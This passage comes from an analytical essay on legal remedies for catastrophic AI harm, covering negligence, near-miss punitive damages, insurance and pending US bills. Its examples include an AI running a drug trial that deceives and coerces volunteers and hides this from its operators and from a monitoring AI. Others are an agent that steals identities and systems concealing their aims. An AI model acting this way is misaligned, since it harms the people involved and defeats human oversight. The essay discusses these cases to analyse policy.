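Some developers have far more than that. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay $20 billion in damages, but that many start-ups might go bankrupt. The figures are from mid-2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day on the stock market, in November 2026. However, a company's market value mostly reflects the profits investors expect, and a catastrophe could destroy much of that value before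 any victim reached court.

### Why negligence may do better

Under strict liability, extra care only makes the developer less likely to lose everything, whereas under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care keeps its assets even if the catastrophe happens. Suppose a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care but not the basic one. The developer then chooses the advanced regime, because it costs $50 million with no damages to pay, while the basic one costs $60 million including expected damages.

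On these figures, negligence gives the developer enough incentive to adopt the advanced regime but not the comprehensive one, although Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive is significant for both. If courts required the comprehensive regime, complying would cost the developer $200 million and ignoring the requirement would cost it $60 million. A court might therefore get more safety from this developer by requiring only the advanced regime.

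The argument also assumes that courts can tell good precautions from bad ones, and that developers expect them to. Even if the court is certain to condemn the basic regime, the developer will choose the advanced one only if it thinks the court is at least 60 percent likely to accept it. If the court is certain to accept the advanced regime, the developer will choose it only if it thinks the court is at least 80 percent likely to condemn the basic one. After a $200 billion catastrophe, a jury may not believe that any developer was careful. A developer that expects to be found liable whatever it does has the same incentives as under strict liability.

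Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability would give a company's lawyers less influence over its decisions. Under negligence, they can tell executives that good testing offers some protection against bankruptcy. Without that argument, more of the decisions will be made by programmers and businesspeople, who may be less sensitive to the risk. This seems plausible, and it doesn't depend on courts being as precise as the arithmetic requires.

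Under either rule, victims would receive at most 2.5 cents for each dollar of harm, and under negligence they would receive nothing from a careful developer.

### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil wants courts to charge developers for catastrophic risks when a smaller accident reveals them. In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its operators and from another AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes 100 participants seriously ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm.

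The company can afford the $10 million in compensation. But suppose the jury also finds that using such a deceptive system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk was $2 billion, so Weil would give each participant another $20 million in punitive damages. Companies that expected such awards would have to take the risk of catastrophe into account, even though no court could collect $1 trillion from them.

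American law normally allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a company that wrongly believed its system was safe may have shown neither. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement.

The size of the award is a harder problem, because $20 million per participant is 200 times each one's compensation, and the Supreme Court's usual limit is less than ten times. At nine times, the participants would receive $90 million in punitive damages in total, or 4.5 percent of what Weil's calculation requires. Weil notes that some precedents allow higher ratios. In TXO v. Alliance (1993), for instance, the Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more. But in Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company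 for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that group would include almost everyone at risk from a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

A statute could not override these limits, because they come from the Constitution. A legislature might have more success with a fine payable to the government, though the Constitution forbids excessive fines too.

#### How would a jury know the risk?

The award also depends on the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. If the jury put that risk at 0.02 percent, the punitive damages would be $200 million, and at 2 percent they would be $20 billion. Each side could find experts to defend its preferred figure.

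One of Weil's two replies is that regulators also have to estimate catastrophic risk, at least implicitly, and earlier, before any system has failed. This is true, but a regulator often needs a less exact estimate than a jury, which has to name a sum. To decide whether to require the comprehensive regime in Ramakrishnan's example, a regulator only has to know whether the catastrophe would cost more than $37.5 billion.

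The other reply, which Weil gave in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, is that juries only need to be roughly right on average, because a company decides whether to take a risk based on how much it expects to pay. But this works only if the company can afford the highest awards. Suppose the correct award is $2 billion, and juries award $20 billion in one case out of ten and nothing in the others. The average award is correct, but a developer worth $5 billion expects to pay only $500 million.

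#### What if the near miss never comes?

The $20 million figure is right only if a near miss is certain to happen and the victims are certain to win. If the chance of both is 10 percent, the developer's expected punitive damages are $200 million, not $2 billion. To make up the difference, the court would have to award each victim $200 million, or 2,000 times the compensation.

Courts could use this same multiplier for any harm that often goes without a lawsuit, and the developer's wealth limits it in the same way. For a developer worth $5 billion, expected damages cannot reach $2 billion unless a near-miss case has at least a 40 percent chance of success. If the chance is lower, the developer cannot pay the punitive damages required, so the judgment-proof problem returns.

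Weil accepts this limit but sees no strong reason to think near misses are unlikely. A hospital chatbot might well make small mistakes before large ones, but there might be no near misses with a system clever enough to hide its aims until it could do serious harm.

Weil also concedes that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent large ones. In the clinical trial, the company might require a person to phone each volunteer. That would stop this kind of deception and avoid the lawsuit, but the system would be just as prone to deceive people elsewhere.

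Weil also notes that an American judgment may be worthless against a developer abroad unless countries agree to enforce each other's rulings, and that a private company may be unable to protect its models from a foreign state's hackers. Other harms are too indirect for a court to address. If Meta published a model, Chinese developers learned from it, and OpenAI then cut corners to stay ahead, nobody could plausibly sue Meta for an accident at OpenAI. For that reason, Weil thinks open-weight models may need direct regulation.

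### Insurance against AI harm

Weil's other remedy is compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor hold enough capital of its own would not be allowed to deploy the model. An insured developer would start paying for the risk immediately, through its premiums, instead of only after a disaster.

If the $5 billion developer had to buy $20 billion of insurance, which Trout considers about the most that commercial insurers could provide, $25 billion would be at stake, including its own assets. That is more than enough to make the advanced regime worth buying, but not the comprehensive one. The result depends on the insurer charging less for a safer model. If the premium is the same whatever the developer does, insurance makes the problem worse, because the developer has transferred most of the risk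 and gains little by reducing it.

Developers cannot currently buy nearly that much insurance. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to the CSIS think-tank report *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). That would pay for 0.15 percent of a $200 billion catastrophe.

Ordinary businesses that use AI may soon have less cover too. More than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could leave a business without cover. However, AIG has said it has no current plans to use its new exclusions, and most businesses can still insure against physical injuries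 that defective AI causes.

These exclusions could leave deployers unable to pay for much smaller harms. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a clinic paid $20,000 for a year of model use and then owed an injured patient $5 million, it could recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI under such terms. The patient, who did not sign that contract, could still sue OpenAI directly but would have to prove a case against it.

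Insurers are understandably cautious. They normally rely on only a few customers having accidents at the same time, but thousands of businesses may use the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers also can't easily see which models a customer uses or how carefully.

#### Lessons from cyber insurance

Insurers have faced similar difficulties with computer security for more than twenty years. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurance did little to make companies safer and that AI insurance may do no better.

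Insurers lacked data on cyberattacks because most victims did not have to report them. Past claims also predicted future losses poorly when attackers changed their methods. Insurers failed to foresee the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Cyber insurers also struggled to judge individual customers. Most relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, partly because closer inspection might have driven customers to competitors. They set premiums mainly by a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers did not know which precautions worked best, and the lawyers they hired sometimes preferred not to write down what had gone wrong, in case a plaintiff obtained the record. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers will likewise help companies limit their liability without making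 their models safer.

This evidence is a strong argument against relying on insurers for harms that are hard to see, such as chatbot-assisted fraud. It applies less to self-driving cars, whose crashes are frequent and public, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to manage that risk fairly well. For other AI harms, they favour mandatory incident reports, which would give insurers and regulators the data that cyber insurers lacked.

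#### When could insurers make AI safer?

Trout is more optimistic that insurers can help with rare disasters than with everyday accidents, which reverses the usual view of what insurers do well. Trout argues that customers already punish a company whose product often hurts them, so insurers have little to add there. A catastrophe mostly harms people who aren't customers, and developers may neglect that risk for reasons besides their limited assets. They are racing for market share, and their founders may be overconfident. Competitors also get much of the benefit of a company's safety research and share the damage to the industry's reputation if that company has a disaster.

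Trout expected the judgment-proof problem to be the main distortion and was surprised to conclude that it was not. The argument rests partly on a thought experiment about whether Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. Trout guesses they would not, but this is only an intuition. If it is right, Weil's near-miss damages would also be less effective, because a founder who is sure that a model is safe will not expect to pay them.

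An outside insurer could help because its managers do not share the founder's enthusiasm. Trout thinks a law would have to require insurance only against catastrophes, since a broader requirement covering routine accidents would do less good. It would also have to ban pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, and encourage the leading developers to use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they owned together. With a single insurer, developers could not shop around for the least strict one. But a mutual's owners would also be its customers, and they might prefer low premiums to strict inspections.

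### The Price-Anderson scheme

Nuclear power is the most common model for insuring catastrophic risk from AI. Private insurers would not cover the whole risk of a reactor accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. It requires operators to buy insurance and limits their liability. Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 2065.

An operator now buys $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large American reactor must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. Together, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for anything beyond that. Since each owner may have to pay for another's accident, each has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants.

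A similar pool would work differently for AI because there are few leading developers. If five companies split a $15 billion layer equally, each would owe $3 billion. They would have a stronger reason than reactor owners to watch one another, but a small developer might be unable to pay its share.

A limit on liability also affects rich and poor developers differently. In Ramakrishnan's example, a $16 billion limit doesn't change what a developer worth $5 billion could lose, and the compulsory insurance would improve its incentives if the premiums reflected its precautions. But without the limit, a developer worth $1 trillion would face the full $200 billion, enough to make the comprehensive regime worthwhile. With $16 billion at stake, it would choose only the advanced regime, so the scheme would reduce the precautions taken by the developer best able to pay for the damage.

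Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested Price-Anderson as a possible model. Weil objects for roughly this reason, arguing that limiting liability makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims. Nuclear regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so, unlike AI regulators, they do not need damages to encourage new precautions.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar federal guarantee for AI. It notes that Price-Anderson covers about a hundred reactors in known places under one federal agency, while AI models run in thousands of businesses and anyone can copy an open-weight model.

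### Asking a court to stop the harm in advance

An injunction does not depend on how much money the defendant has. In November, non-profit groups sued five AI companies under California's unfair competition law, asking a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. In their case, the groups quote the companies' own leaders on the dangers of AI.

The requirement that the groups have lost money or property may be easier to meet than it sounds. In California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can qualify by spending staff time responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as that time is not spent on the lawsuit itself.

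It will be much harder to persuade a judge to prohibit something because it might cause a catastrophe. In 2008 two men sued the US government in Hawaii because they feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2010, ruling that a speculative fear of future harm was not enough and that an order against the US government would not stop a machine run by a European organisation.

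The AI groups have better evidence, including break-ins by AI agents, and they have sued the companies that build the models. Their case is also in a state court, where the federal rules on standing do not apply. But they face a similar difficulty, because an order against five American companies would not bind developers in China. A judge may also be reluctant to decide the future of an entire industry under a general law on business practices, and may leave the question to legislators. A narrower order, such as one to isolate dangerous tests from the internet, would be much easier to justify and enforce.

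### Combining safety rules with liability

Regulators can punish a company for a missing precaution while it still has money. In Ramakrishnan's example, the comprehensive regime costs the developer $145 million more than the basic one, after allowing for expected damages. A fine larger than that would make the developer adopt the comprehensive regime if inspectors were certain to discover a violation. If they discovered only half of violations, the fine would have to exceed $290 million. A company worth $5 billion could easily pay either fine. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far too small to make the developer switch.

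This is the main reason for adding rules to liability when a company may be unable to pay. As in Shavell's model, the threat of damages can still make some companies exceed the legal minimum. Suppose the law requires the advanced regime. A developer worth $100 billion would adopt the comprehensive one, even if the regulator did not know that regime existed, because the developer has more than $37.5 billion to lose.

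The $5 billion developer would do only what the law required, even if its model was just as dangerous. But a legal minimum strict enough for that developer may burden companies whose models pose much less risk.

Liability adds to regulation only if companies that obey the rules can still be sued. Shavell argued that if compliance protected them from lawsuits, no company would do more than the rules require. Weil makes a similar point in the AXRP interview and recommends that any new safety law state that it does not displace tort claims.

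### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals for regulating advanced AI in the United States. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. The bills would address different obstacles to a successful lawsuit.

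| Problem with liability | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot see the danger | Independent organisations would check models | Independent organisations would check models | Government evaluators would work inside companies |
| Courts lack a clear standard of care | No binding federal safety standards | Models would need approval before release | Models would have to meet government standards |
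| Nobody could pay for the damage | The government could block a dangerous model | No release without approval | The government could block a model, issue emergency orders and limit the growth of capabilities |

FRONTIER would do most to help people notice danger. The first version, which Trahan co-sponsored with the Republican Jay Obernolte in July, included independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But an audit has limited force without a binding standard. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for mandatory standards set by the government, which FRONTIER would not provide.

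MONITOR addresses the problem of companies that cannot pay more directly, by requiring government approval before a model is released. But that approval would come too late for dangers that arise during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

The SAFE AI bill would cover more of that gap because evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. Evaluators inside OpenAI might also have heard about the warning signs in May and June. The bill would also require incident reports and impose civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

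SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could fill the gap left by vicarious liability, which does not cover AI agents. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a Rhode Island bill with a similar purpose, which Weil helped design. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities. Under the bill, the victims would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person had done it. The original developer would then have to pay if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct.

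That would help with harms a developer can afford to pay for, but not with a catastrophe. For catastrophes, the important part of SAFE AI is the power to stop a model or slow the growth of its capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider timing the bill's biggest problem. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

None of the bills would solve the problem of tracing an open-weight model after its release. The developer also cannot withdraw the model later, so checks before release are especially valuable for such models. American checks would do nothing about a model that a foreign developer published abroad.

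### Do regulators know enough?

The main argument against all three bills is that a government agency understands advanced AI less well than the companies building it. Weil expects some rules to be too strict and others too lax. Rules are good at spreading precautions that already work, but they give companies little reason to invent better ones. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a legislature has to settle on some level of risk before it can write a rule. Liability doesn't require that agreement, because what a company pays depends on the harm that occurs.

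This is a good argument for relying on liability when harms are small and frequent enough for companies to learn from them. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, because companies would learn what they needed to know only when the disaster happened. Near-miss damages would not avoid the disagreement either, because the jury would have to decide which experts to believe.

Regulators can also do useful work, such as the independent checks that Ramakrishnan recommends, without knowing the best design for a model. An inspector with some expertise can ask to see test results or ask why a company ignored an alarm. Such inspections would also produce the information that a regulator needs to write better rules.

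### The cost to innovation

Weil argues that, for the same reduction in risk, rules hold back innovation more than liability does, because rules apply to safe and dangerous projects alike. Weil cites nuclear power as a warning. Reactors have proved much safer than coal or gas plants, but Weil thinks strict regulation after 1974 almost entirely stifled the industry. If AI benefits people who do not pay for it, Weil would subsidise those benefits directly instead of letting developers avoid the cost of their accidents.

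If a model would provide $4 billion of benefits a year, delaying its release by three months costs society $1 billion. That delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. For a model that could do at most $1 billion of damage, no reduction in risk could justify the delay. Approval rules therefore make most sense if they apply only to models with dangerous capabilities. A developer's size is a poor criterion, since a small company can release a dangerous model and is less likely to be able to pay for the damage.

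The three bills would also let states add stricter rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law should replace state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Weil, responding to similar concerns, argues that strict liability avoids this problem because it gives a company the same basic incentive in every state, with no separate list of requirements to follow. The incentive to prevent harm would be the same, but a developer would still face different courts, time limits and rules of proof. A single federal standard would be cheaper to follow, but states could not raise it if Congress set it too low.
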